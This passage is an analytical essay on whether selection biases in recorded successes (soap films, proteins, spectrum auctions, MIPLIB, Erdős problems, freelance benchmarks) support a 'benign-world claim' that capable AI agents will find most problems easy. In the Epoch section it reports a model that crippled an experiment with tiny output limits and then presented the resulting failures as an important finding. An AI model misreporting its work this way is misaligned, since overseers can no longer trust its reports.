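Physical systems sometimes seem to solve NP-hard problems. According to computer science folklore, if you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, the soap film quickly forms the shortest network of lines connecting the pegs, which is NP-hard to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried this with arrangements of three to seven pegs and reported the results in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more it often did not. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network.

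The film had settled into a *local optimum*, an arrangement that no small change would improve. A rock in a mountain crevice is stuck in the same way, because it would have to roll uphill before it could reach the valley. Proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into low-energy shapes, could get stuck too. Folding is NP-hard in simplified models, yet natural proteins usually fold quickly and reliably.

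Aaronson's explanation is that evolution probably selected proteins without troublesome local optima, because an organism that relied on a protein with an unpredictable shape would be at a disadvantage. Prions, misfolded proteins that can cause disease, are one exception. Aaronson saw no particular reason for an artificial protein built to represent a hard SAT formula to fold as quickly or reliably as a natural one.

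The success of natural proteins is therefore weak evidence that nature can solve hard optimization problems. It isn't even clear that proteins always reach the lowest possible energy. An organism needs its protein to take the same useful shape every time, whether or not some other shape has less energy.

Aaronson gave no measurements to support this explanation, but it can be tested. If selection is responsible, proteins with random sequences should fold much less reliably than natural ones. If random ones folded about as well, the ease of folding would come from the physics of amino-acid chains, and evolution would have had little to filter out.

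Databases of known protein structures are also filtered. Researchers have to measure a protein's shape, for instance by growing crystals of it and scattering X-rays off them. This is difficult if the protein keeps changing shape, so the databases over-represent proteins with stable shapes. A program that predicts these structures well may do worse on proteins that nobody could measure.

Evolution resembles the engineering filter because it changed which proteins exist, whereas the database filter only makes proteins look easier to predict.

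### Markets that clear

The example of milk on the shelves in *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?* is also meant to show that the world solves a hard problem. In Barak's summary, the economists believe that if the market can find an equilibrium, your laptop can too.

One difficulty with the example is that "equilibrium" has two meanings. The hardness result Barak mentioned concerns *Nash equilibrium*, in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Milk on the shelves is evidence of a *market equilibrium*, in which supply matches demand. A reader pointed this out but added that finding a market equilibrium may be hard for similar reasons. Another reader thought that economies are only ever near equilibrium and keep moving towards it. Announcing next year's phone, for example, changes the right price for this year's.

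A shop can also find the right price for milk by trial and error. If other prices stay the same, a higher price for milk leads people to buy less and farmers to produce more. So the shop can tell which way to move the price by seeing whether milk is left over or runs out. If the right price is between nothing and ten dollars, the shop could find it to the nearest cent in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. This doesn't work if the goods are all different and the value of one depends on who gets the others.

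Television channels are such goods, and the auction is a well-documented case of Barak's suggestion that society picks rules that make equilibrium reachable. Suppose a wireless company would pay \$10 million for a channel that two stations use in different areas, and the channel is worth \$3 million to each station. A sale could benefit all three. But the company needs both areas, so either station can hold out for almost \$7 million, leaving \$3 million for the other. If both hold out, they demand almost \$14 million in total and the sale fails. With hundreds of stations, Newman and colleagues expected that private bargaining would have led to very little trade.

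Congress solved this by changing what the stations owned. The 2012 law protected each station's coverage but not its particular channel. If a station asked for too much, the FCC could move it to another channel and buy out a different station in the same area. Stations that had each been able to block a sale now had to compete. The FCC then chose an auction in which the owner of a single station only had to work out what the licence was worth. This market cleared partly because people had redesigned the problem, which is the engineering filter.

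People also tend to draw their examples from markets that exist, because missing markets are hard to notice. Shoppers see milk on the shelves because buyers and sellers agreed on a price, but they don't see what would have been sold in a market that never formed. Before the auction, few viewers would have noticed that no one was trading television channels, because the stations kept broadcasting.

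## What happened when stronger solvers met the leftover problems

People can retry written problems that earlier solvers failed to solve, though they can't count markets that never formed. If people mainly record the problems they can solve because the rest are hard, the leftover problems should remain hard to solve as solvers improve. If better solvers soon solve many of them, those problems were only too hard for the solvers of the time.

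### Integer programs that changed status

In MIPLIB, a library of mixed-integer programs, an instance is *easy* if a leading solver finishes it within an hour on a current PC. It is *hard* if someone has solved it, but only with more time or a specialised algorithm. It is *open* if nobody has found a solution and proved it optimal. The instance stays the same, so a move from hard to easy usually means that solvers or computers have improved.

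Many instances have changed category. In the 2010 edition of MIPLIB, vpphard2 went from hard to easy when the commercial solver Gurobi solved it in about two minutes. Another solver, CPLEX, took about 55 minutes on berlin_5_8_0, just fast enough for it to count as easy too. The instance ns1663818 was open until the solver SCIP solved it in about ten days, which made it hard. In December 2019, the maintainers of MIPLIB announced the first solutions to ten instances of the 2017 edition. In 2024, 30 instances changed status, and at least 16 became easy.

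So many of the leftovers were not permanently hard. But a list of changes is also a filtered record, because it omits instances on which solvers made no progress. The 30 changes in 2024 amount to less than 3% of the 1,065 instances in the main collection. To estimate how often retrying a leftover succeeds, one would also need to know how many hard and open instances people retried without success.

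### Better algorithms and faster machines

Faster computers alone help little with a problem that takes exponential time. If a method's running time doubles with every extra variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. So it matters how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

For integer programming, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware improvements. At that rate, a model that took nine days would take about a second on the same machine. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a study by Koch and colleagues that compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020. Citing that study and another, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speed-up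 since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, from algorithms and hardware combined. A model that used to take twelve days would now take between about a second and 17 minutes.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of instances, so two decades of work on algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of work on hardware.

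Speed-up factors can understate progress on the leftover problems, because calculating one requires running times from both the old solver and the new one, and the old solver has none for an instance it never finished.

They can also overstate progress on problems outside the libraries, because developers test their solvers on the libraries' instances. MIRPLib, a collection of problems about routing ships and managing the stocks they carry, gives an example from 2018. Four of its more difficult instances had just entered MIPLIB, all classed as open. That label reflected what general-purpose solvers could do, and their best solutions were far worse than those shipping specialists already had on MIRPLib's website. The maintainers concluded that commercial solvers still struggled with such instances unless someone added a purpose-built algorithm.

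### Counting failures on the Erdős problems

Mathematics has a much older set of leftover problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that people now use to test AI. In October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it listed 652 of 1,217 as open.

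Some of these problems were listed as open even though a solution had already been published. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions already published.

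Others had never received much attention. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that the Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises his view that if one went unsolved for 50 years until an AI system solved it, the most likely reason is that nobody had really tried.

Tao also warned about selective reporting in a post about AI tools and repeated the point in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

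A few counts include the failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* put the success rate in early 2026 at one to two per cent. Another team had an AI system screen 700 conjectures labelled open and asked experts to evaluate the results. This work led to progress on 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

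The most controlled test is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Before any model ran, Bloom picked 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of \$300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite an earlier experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection.

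These rates look very different from those in published papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed mathematics papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved, which leaves 521 presumably resolved in full.

| Count | Problems or statements | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Database of AI attempts | not given | 1–2% |
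| Screening of conjectures labelled open | 700 | 13 (1.9%), some from the literature |
| Proof search by Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Papers that made substantial use of AI | 717 | 521 (73%) |

For the reporting filter alone to explain the gap, a success would have to be almost 90 times as likely as a failure to get into a paper. But the papers also differed from FrontierMath Erdős in their problems and methods. Human mathematicians worked on the papers too, and 36 of the records concern problems first proposed in 2026, which people had had little time to try. The filter therefore explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

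The 3% rate is also low for reasons that have little to do with most open problems. Bloom looked for difficult conjectures among those that a year of AI attempts had left unsolved. A model might also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, because Lean's library lacks many standard results. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

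### What more money bought

The test also gives some idea of how quickly the leftover problems get harder. The main run cost about \$20,000 and settled two conjectures, or about \$10,000 each, counting failed attempts. The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra and larger budgets, which brought the total to over \$220,000. These settled three more conjectures at about \$67,000 each, though some of the extra money went on solving the first two again. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. One would expect this pattern if the easier problems are solved first.

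However, the order in which the problems were solved would have been hard to guess. Problem 74 concerns infinite networks that can almost be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match. Any piece with $n$ points can be coloured this way after deleting at most $f(n)$ links, where $f(n)$ grows without limit but possibly extremely slowly. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether such a network could still need infinitely many colours, and suspected that it could, however slowly $f(n)$ grows. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if $f(n)$ grows slowly enough. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary. An expert had picked the problem as one of the most difficult and interesting still open, but the model solved it in all six of its attempts, once for only \$47.

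Problem 1 was harder for the model, which solved it in two of four attempts, at \$405 and \$1,384. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. The task is to choose $n$ whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum, while keeping the largest number small. The powers of two work, with $2^{n-1}$ as the largest, but some sets do slightly better, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable $n$, the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of $2^n$.

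### When famous problems fell

Neglect can't explain the solution to Problem 1, and it is an even weaker explanation for the most famous results of 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Bloom had earlier criticised using his website as a benchmark, partly because so many of the solved problems were obscure. He and Adamczewski now consider this result and the solutions to two other well-studied problems a watershed.

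In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, and a group of independent mathematicians verified them with several proof-checkers within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Their result was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

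AI has therefore solved some problems that were not neglected, but neglect still accounts for most of its successes by number, at least among the Erdős problems. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five problems of the calibre of his 68, compared with about a hundred that it had helped mark as "solved" months earlier.

The fact that a problem was unsolved was thus a poor guide to how hard the next solver would find it, whether or not people had worked on it. One reason may be that mathematicians were working toward the wrong answer, and failed attempts to prove a false statement are little evidence of how hard it is to refute. The unit distance conjecture and Erdős's conjecture in Problem 1 were both false, and Erdős had guessed wrongly about Problem 74. The Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, another well-known problem, was also false. Alpöge presented a counterexample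 in July 2026 that he said Claude had found.

AI's success on some famous problems doesn't show that most of them are now easy. AI companies have disclosed little about which problems they tried, so failed attempts can go unreported whether the problem is the Riemann hypothesis or an obscure question about sets of integers. GPT-6 Astra left 63 of Bloom's 68 conjectures unsolved, although later models may do better.

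### Freelance projects and office work

Freelance projects that AI agents once failed are another set of leftover problems. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If that model also succeeded on every project the earlier agent had completed, it completed about four in ten of the projects the earlier agent had failed.

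The first projects that AI agents completed were not typical of the rest. Scale AI reported that the early agents succeeded mostly at producing audio and images from a simple prompt, such as sound effects and logos, along with some reports. They failed at complicated editing and at briefs with many precise steps. A client who judged AI by those first successes would have overestimated it. It would also have been a mistake to assume in 2025 that the other 97.5% of projects would stay out of reach, because later agents completed some of them within about a year.

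The same model did much worse on another set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tests models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average against that standard, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work it produced.

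Task selection may explain much of the difference. A freelance project has passed several filters before it reaches a benchmark. A client had to decide that a stranger could do the work, describe it in a brief and supply the necessary files. A professional then had to finish it, because the benchmark needs a human result for comparison. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher instead proposed picking tasks that people do regularly. These include designing graphics and planning research, and employees often rely on unwritten context to do them.

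*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on those that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

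Epoch's result also reflects filtering for hard tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Had they kept it, at least one of the six models would probably have passed a task in November. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, models could fail every remaining task indefinitely while doing a growing share of the organisation's work.

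### Problems that people had already posed

Someone had chosen to pose each of these leftover problems. Somebody had written each MIPLIB instance as a set of constraints, Erdős had thought each of his problems worth asking or repeating, and a client had been willing to pay for each freelance project. Even Epoch's less tidy tasks were ones that its employees already knew how to do. Stronger solvers have solved many problems that earlier ones could not, but nobody has tested these solvers on the questions that people dropped before writing them down.

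Some of the hardest problems in mathematics may never reach a list of open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. A mathematician who never finds the right statement can't add it to a list, so a stronger solver never gets to try it.

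## Whether the argument undercuts the claim of a benign world

The questions that nobody posed also matter for a wider argument about capable agents, whether people, companies or AI systems. Software solves most of the hard-looking problems that people give it. If those problems are typical of what a capable agent must solve to reach its goals, the agent will find most of its problems easy too. This conclusion, the *benign-world claim*, concerns only difficulty, so a world could be benign in this sense for an agent that does a great deal of harm.

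### The inference and its defenders

The inference assumes that solvers succeed on most of the instances people observe, and that these instances are a fair sample of those a capable agent will face. Hardly anyone states the whole inference, but several people defend parts of it.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer on technology, supplies evidence for the premise about solvers. Logistics companies plan routes and security researchers run SAT solvers all the time, although both problems are intractable in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A planning program handled a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. But these examples have been through the filters. The tour is famous because the attempt worked, and the formula, which even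 the program's developer called an extreme case, came from a standard set of competition problems.

Gwern wrote the essay to answer critics such as the writer Ramez Naam, who expect computational complexity to keep AI weak. That only requires casting doubt on their premises, and Gwern wasn't trying to prove that the world is benign.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to the full claim in a 2013 online discussion about whether AI systems that design better AI systems could quickly become far more capable than people. He said that in his picture of this process, nobody ever has to solve an NP-hard problem, except at trivial sizes. Another participant replied that this needed an argument, and that it was unclear why the burden of proof should fall on those who expect hard problems.

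### What evolution's success shows

Much of that discussion was about proteins, because an AI that could design new ones might use them to build microscopic machinery. One side argued that the search for useful proteins must be fairly regular, or evolution could not have found them. Evolution often changes a single amino acid at a time, and a protein of 300 amino acids has only 5,700 such variants, compared with about $10^{390}$ possible sequences of the same length. If the useful sequences were scattered at random, evolution would almost never have found one next to another. Proteins evidently differ in this respect from cryptographic hash functions, where changing one letter of the input produces an unrelated output.

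The other side distinguished natural protein folding from protein design. In nature, a chain of amino acids folds, and if the result is useless, the organism does without it. A designer might start from a chosen result, such as an enzyme for a particular reaction, and have to work backwards to a sequence that produces it. Working backwards can be much harder than running the physics forwards, just as recovering two large primes from their product is harder than multiplying them. Evolution never had to produce a particular protein on request, so its record can't contain any failures to do so.

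According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, the proteins that evolution kept fall into only a few thousand families of shapes. A designer might want a protein with a shape outside those families.

A participant in the 2013 discussion described how easily a protein can leave the familiar region. Large proteins often consist of sections that fold almost independently, which makes them nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The participant's laboratory had rewritten a gene so that the cell would build the same sequence of amino acids much faster. Each section then emerged before the previous one had finished folding. The sections were separable only at the speed at which cells normally build the protein, so they interfered with one another and the protein didn't work.

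### Which filters the agent's problems pass through

Selection undermines the premise that the solved instances are a fair sample of real-world problems. It doesn't undermine the premise about solvers, since they did solve those instances. It also doesn't show that the world is hostile, just as the collapse of the shoddy houses of 1850 doesn't show that most houses then were shoddy.

The recorded problems could also be a fair sample of those an agent would face. If the agent picks its problems as people do, and works among things that people have made tractable, its problems will have passed through the same posing and engineering filters as the recorded ones. The reporting filter, however, would make no difference to the agent, because a failure that nobody publishes still keeps it from achieving its goal.

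In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 problems were easy. In a variant, designers first reworked half of the hard ones. The table shows how much this matters by giving the share of easy problems in each case, with the same posing and reporting rates as before.

| Set of problems | Nothing reworked | Half of the hard ones reworked |
|---|---|---|
| The published record | 92% | over 98% |
| Problems of an agent that chooses as people do | 69% | 93% |
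| Problems of an agent that cannot choose | 20% | 60% |

The strength of the selection argument depends on the agent's situation. An agent that can choose its problems in a reworked world does nearly as well as the record suggests, but one that can't choose, in a world nobody has reworked, fails on four problems in five. Defenders of the benign-world claim can reply that the situation will usually be favourable.

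### Many routes to a goal

The simplest reply is that a capable agent doesn't have to solve any particular problem. In the 2013 discussion, someone suggested that an AI unable to predict how proteins fold in general could design one with such a strong tendency towards a single shape that even a crude simulation would predict it correctly. The AI could also modify existing proteins. Gwern makes the same point about engineering. A self-driving car can make up for having worse vision than a person by using a laser scanner, which would only distract a human driver.

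Choice can make up for a great deal of difficulty. Suppose an agent has 20 independent routes to its goal, and each has a probability of only 0.1 of being easy. The probability that at least one is easy is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

Now suppose that someone else gives the agent 20 tasks and it has to complete them all. Each is easy with probability 0.95, again independently. The probability that all of them are easy is

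$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

The agent with a choice is better off, even though 90% of its problems are hard and only 5% of the other agent's are. For the second agent to have an 88% chance of finding all 20 tasks easy, each task would need about a 99.4% chance of being easy.

Correlation moves the two figures in opposite directions. Twenty routes to a new drug might all require predicting the behaviour of the same protein. They would then be easy or hard together, and the agent would have only one chance. Twenty imposed tasks might similarly all depend on one method. In the middle column of the next table, a common cause of this kind has an even chance of deciding all 20 cases at once, and otherwise the cases are independent.

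| | Independent | Even chance of a common cause | Always a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 routes is easy (0.1 each) | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| All of 20 tasks are easy (0.95 each) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Even moderate correlation reverses the comparison, so listing many routes doesn't support the reply unless they differ in what makes them hard. Difficulties that offset one another have the opposite effect. The agent would always have an easy route if exactly two of the 20 were easy every time, and the other agent would never finish if exactly one of the 20 tasks were hard every time.

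The agent also has to find out which route is easy. If it can abandon an attempt without harm, it can try each route for an hour and will need at most 20 hours. The search is harder if each attempt uses up money or materials, or warns a competitor.

In most plans, the agent chooses a route but then has to complete every step along it. Suppose each of the 20 routes has 20 steps, all independent. If each step is easy with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one route is easy throughout is only 21%. If the probability is 0.9, the chance is 93%. The benign-world claim can therefore depend on whether the true share of easy steps is 80% or 90%, which can't be determined from a filtered record. The earlier record, in which 92% of problems were easy, is consistent with a true share of 20% if easy problems were 45 times as likely to be recorded as hard ones, and with a true share of 10% if they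 were 100 times as likely.

### A world that people have already engineered

A second reply is that the agent will work with chips, programs, roads and contracts, which people have often shaped so that someone can check or use them. Gwern mentions warehouses where operators have painted lines or put barcodes on the floor, so that a robot can always determine its location without needing to be good at finding its way in general.

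This reply is good but incomplete. A newcomer benefits from the barcodes as much as the people who put them there, but people make things easy for particular purposes. A goto-free program is quick to compile, but that doesn't make it easy to tell whether the program ever stops. The warehouse robot could not find its way in the street outside. An agent that uses common artifacts for their usual purposes gets most of the benefit, while one with unusual aims may get little.

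People have also made some things difficult on purpose, including locks, ciphers and the procedures that stop an employee from emptying a company's bank account. An agent whose aims conflict with its owners' will run into these more often than the typical user whose successes make up the record.

An agent could do more of this engineering itself, for instance by rebuilding the street to suit the robot. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. But control needs resources and often permission, and deciding what to rebuild may also be hard. An intervention can also destroy the structure that made something manageable, as happened with the protein that misfolded when a laboratory sped up its production.

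### Doing better than rivals

Gwern also argues that an agent rarely needs the best possible answer, and quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in general, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours.

Chess shows how a modest advantage adds up. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while the highest rating that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had reached was about 2,882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

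$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(2882-3358)/400}}\approx 0.94$$

per game. Treating this as the chance of winning, and ignoring draws, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Neither player has solved chess.

Repetition helps Komodo here because it can lose two games and still win the match. If one loss ended the contest, its chance of surviving 20 games would be $0.94^{20}$, or about 29%. Small advantages add up over many attempts when only the total counts, but if every attempt must succeed, more attempts make failure more likely, even when the risk in each is small.

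Small improvements can be valuable in business too. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its plans. If it has revenue of \$100 million and costs of \$97 million, cutting costs by 2% raises its profit from \$3 million to \$4.94 million.

A more capable agent can gain only the improvement its rivals haven't made. When ordinary software already finds a route within 0.0474% of the shortest, even a perfect planner can't shorten the route by more than that. Gwern uses the ease of getting close to the best answer to show that complexity won't hold AI back, but that ease also limits how far the agent can pull ahead on that problem. It would have to gain its advantage elsewhere, perhaps by working faster or by noticing a problem nobody else had thought to solve.

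Making this reply also means giving up the benign-world claim. A chess program can beat every human even though chess is far too hard for it to solve. If an agent needs only to outperform its rivals, it may reach its goals in a world full of hard problems, and then the filtering of the record matters much less. Gwern concludes that we can infer little from complexity classes about what an agent can do, except that it can't be omnipotent, and this conclusion doesn't depend on most problems being easy.

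### Tasks, opponents and goals without substitutes

These replies are weakest when someone else sets the task. The FCC had to guarantee a channel to every station that stayed on the air, so it could not swap a station that was hard to place for an easier one. An AI system that must do what its clients ask is in a similar position. It can accept an approximate answer only if they can, and it fails if the one case they care about is hard. The agents that are free to look for an easier problem are mainly those with broad goals and few instructions.

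An opponent can make matters worse by searching for the hard cases. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a popular method for sorting a list. It picks one item, divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and repeats this on each part. If the parts are about equal in size, sorting a million items takes around 20 million comparisons. If the chosen item always belongs at one end, each round removes only that item, and the total rises to about 500 billion. Such lists might hardly ever arise by accident, but an attacker who knows how the program chooses items can send one to bring a website to a halt.

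Choosing the item at random stops an attacker from preparing a bad list in advance. Changing the method can therefore defeat an opponent who relies on a weakness in one method. That doesn't work against a good cipher, which is meant to resist every method.

Even then, someone who wants to read a message may not have to break the cipher. Gwern lists techniques used by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that were revealed in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They include intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping private cables, and stealing keys or obtaining them by subpoena. Only some of the agency's many options involved a hard mathematical problem.

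But the people protecting the message have to block all of those routes. If there are 20 independent routes and each has a 10% chance of being easy for the attacker, there is an 88% chance that the attacker can find an easy one and only a 12% chance that there are none. The same 20 problems therefore make the world benign for the attacker but not for the defenders.

Some goals leave no alternative even without an opponent. If a mathematician wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true, proving a different one won't help. Such a goal may still be within reach, but the agent's chance of success depends on that one problem, and having 20 other problems available doesn't improve it.

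### Arguing from intractability instead

Others conclude the opposite, that complexity theory rules out or severely limits very capable AI. Naam, for example, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is 70% of its own level. Gwern replied that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing, although a capable agent could acquire more. His claim that many real-world problems are exponentially difficult relied on examples such as finding the exact shortest tour, which few people need.

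van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered something stronger, a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless data about human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method, present or future, to look for a program $A$ of limited size. For each situation there is a set $B_s$ of human-like behaviours, out of a set $B$ of all possible ones. The program only has to satisfy

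$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ is a small margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, blind guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program needs to do only slightly better. The engineer doesn't even have to find such a program reliably.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples that each pair a string with a single bit. You are promised that either some efficient program below a given size predicts the bit perfectly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which case holds is intractable.

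Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. You could take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to the method as though they were human behaviour, with the bit as the action. You would then test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program. If that program beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist, and otherwise there is almost certainly none. This would quickly solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

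Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located a flaw in the step that swaps the data. The engineer's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might work on human behaviour and fail on other distributions, so the proof must assume that it works on all of them. Under that assumption, the theorem shows only that no method can learn everything an efficient program could do, which theorists have accepted since the 1980s.

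The same proof would also apply, with no change to the mathematics, if human behaviour were replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a well-known test collection. It would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so more than a decade ago. Guerzhoy adds that the argument would imply that even learning to tell whether a picture is brighter than a given level is intractable. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether all its clauses have only two literals, as in the dinner-party example.

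van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because the engineer's data are so much better than anyone's actual data. That would follow if all their simplifications made the task easier. But allowing any distribution may make it much harder, as Guerzhoy points out, so the theorem gives no bound on the real task in either direction.

They could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes almost everything, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and if they write down the intermediate steps, those steps could become part of the data and make learning easier. One could deliberately leave the steps out, for example by using only messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. Nobody could learn to predict those messages, but they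 are a hand-picked subset of human behaviour, so failing to predict them would show little about the rest.

van Rooij and colleagues also have an explanation for AI's apparent successes. They expect systems trained on human data to be wrong in exponentially many situations, and attribute the impression of human-likeness to lenient tests. This is a selection argument too, in which the tests people run are the filtered sample. It is reasonable to ask for stricter tests. But if every good result counts as a sign that the test was too easy, no observation could count against the theory.

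Even a valid proof wouldn't settle whether the world is benign, because the theorem is about resemblance to people. The chess engine Komodo can win without playing the moves a person would. Similarly, an agent could fail the engineer's test and still find most of its own problems easy.

Van Rooij has kept to her position. In June 2026, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quoted her as saying that AI systems can never be trained to reach human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources. Guerzhoy says nobody has shown whether the structure of human behaviour makes that behaviour tractable to learn. He does not claim to have proved that AI systems can be trained to reach human-level cognition.

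Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on NP-hardness. They argue that AI will never achieve what they call cognitive behaviour in open-ended environments that are *non-ergodic*, meaning roughly that no record of the past, however long, gives averages that will hold in future. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, citing test questions that leaked into the training data, badly constructed tests and developers who optimise for the score.

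Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about benchmarks challenges the same premise as the selection argument, that observed successes are a fair sample. Some of the complaint is probably right, although leaked answers can't explain a proof of something nobody had proved before. But to justify expecting failure, and not just distrusting the successes, they also need to claim that the important problems agents will meet arise in environments of this kind, and that nobody can make those environments more predictable. The barcodes on the warehouse floor made one small environment more predictable.

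A high success rate on recorded instances supports the benign-world claim only if the agent's future problems resemble those instances, and a worst-case theorem supports the pessimists only if the future problems are among the hard cases. Optimists and pessimists therefore both need to know which instances will occur, and neither a solver's record nor a proof of NP-hardness provides that information.

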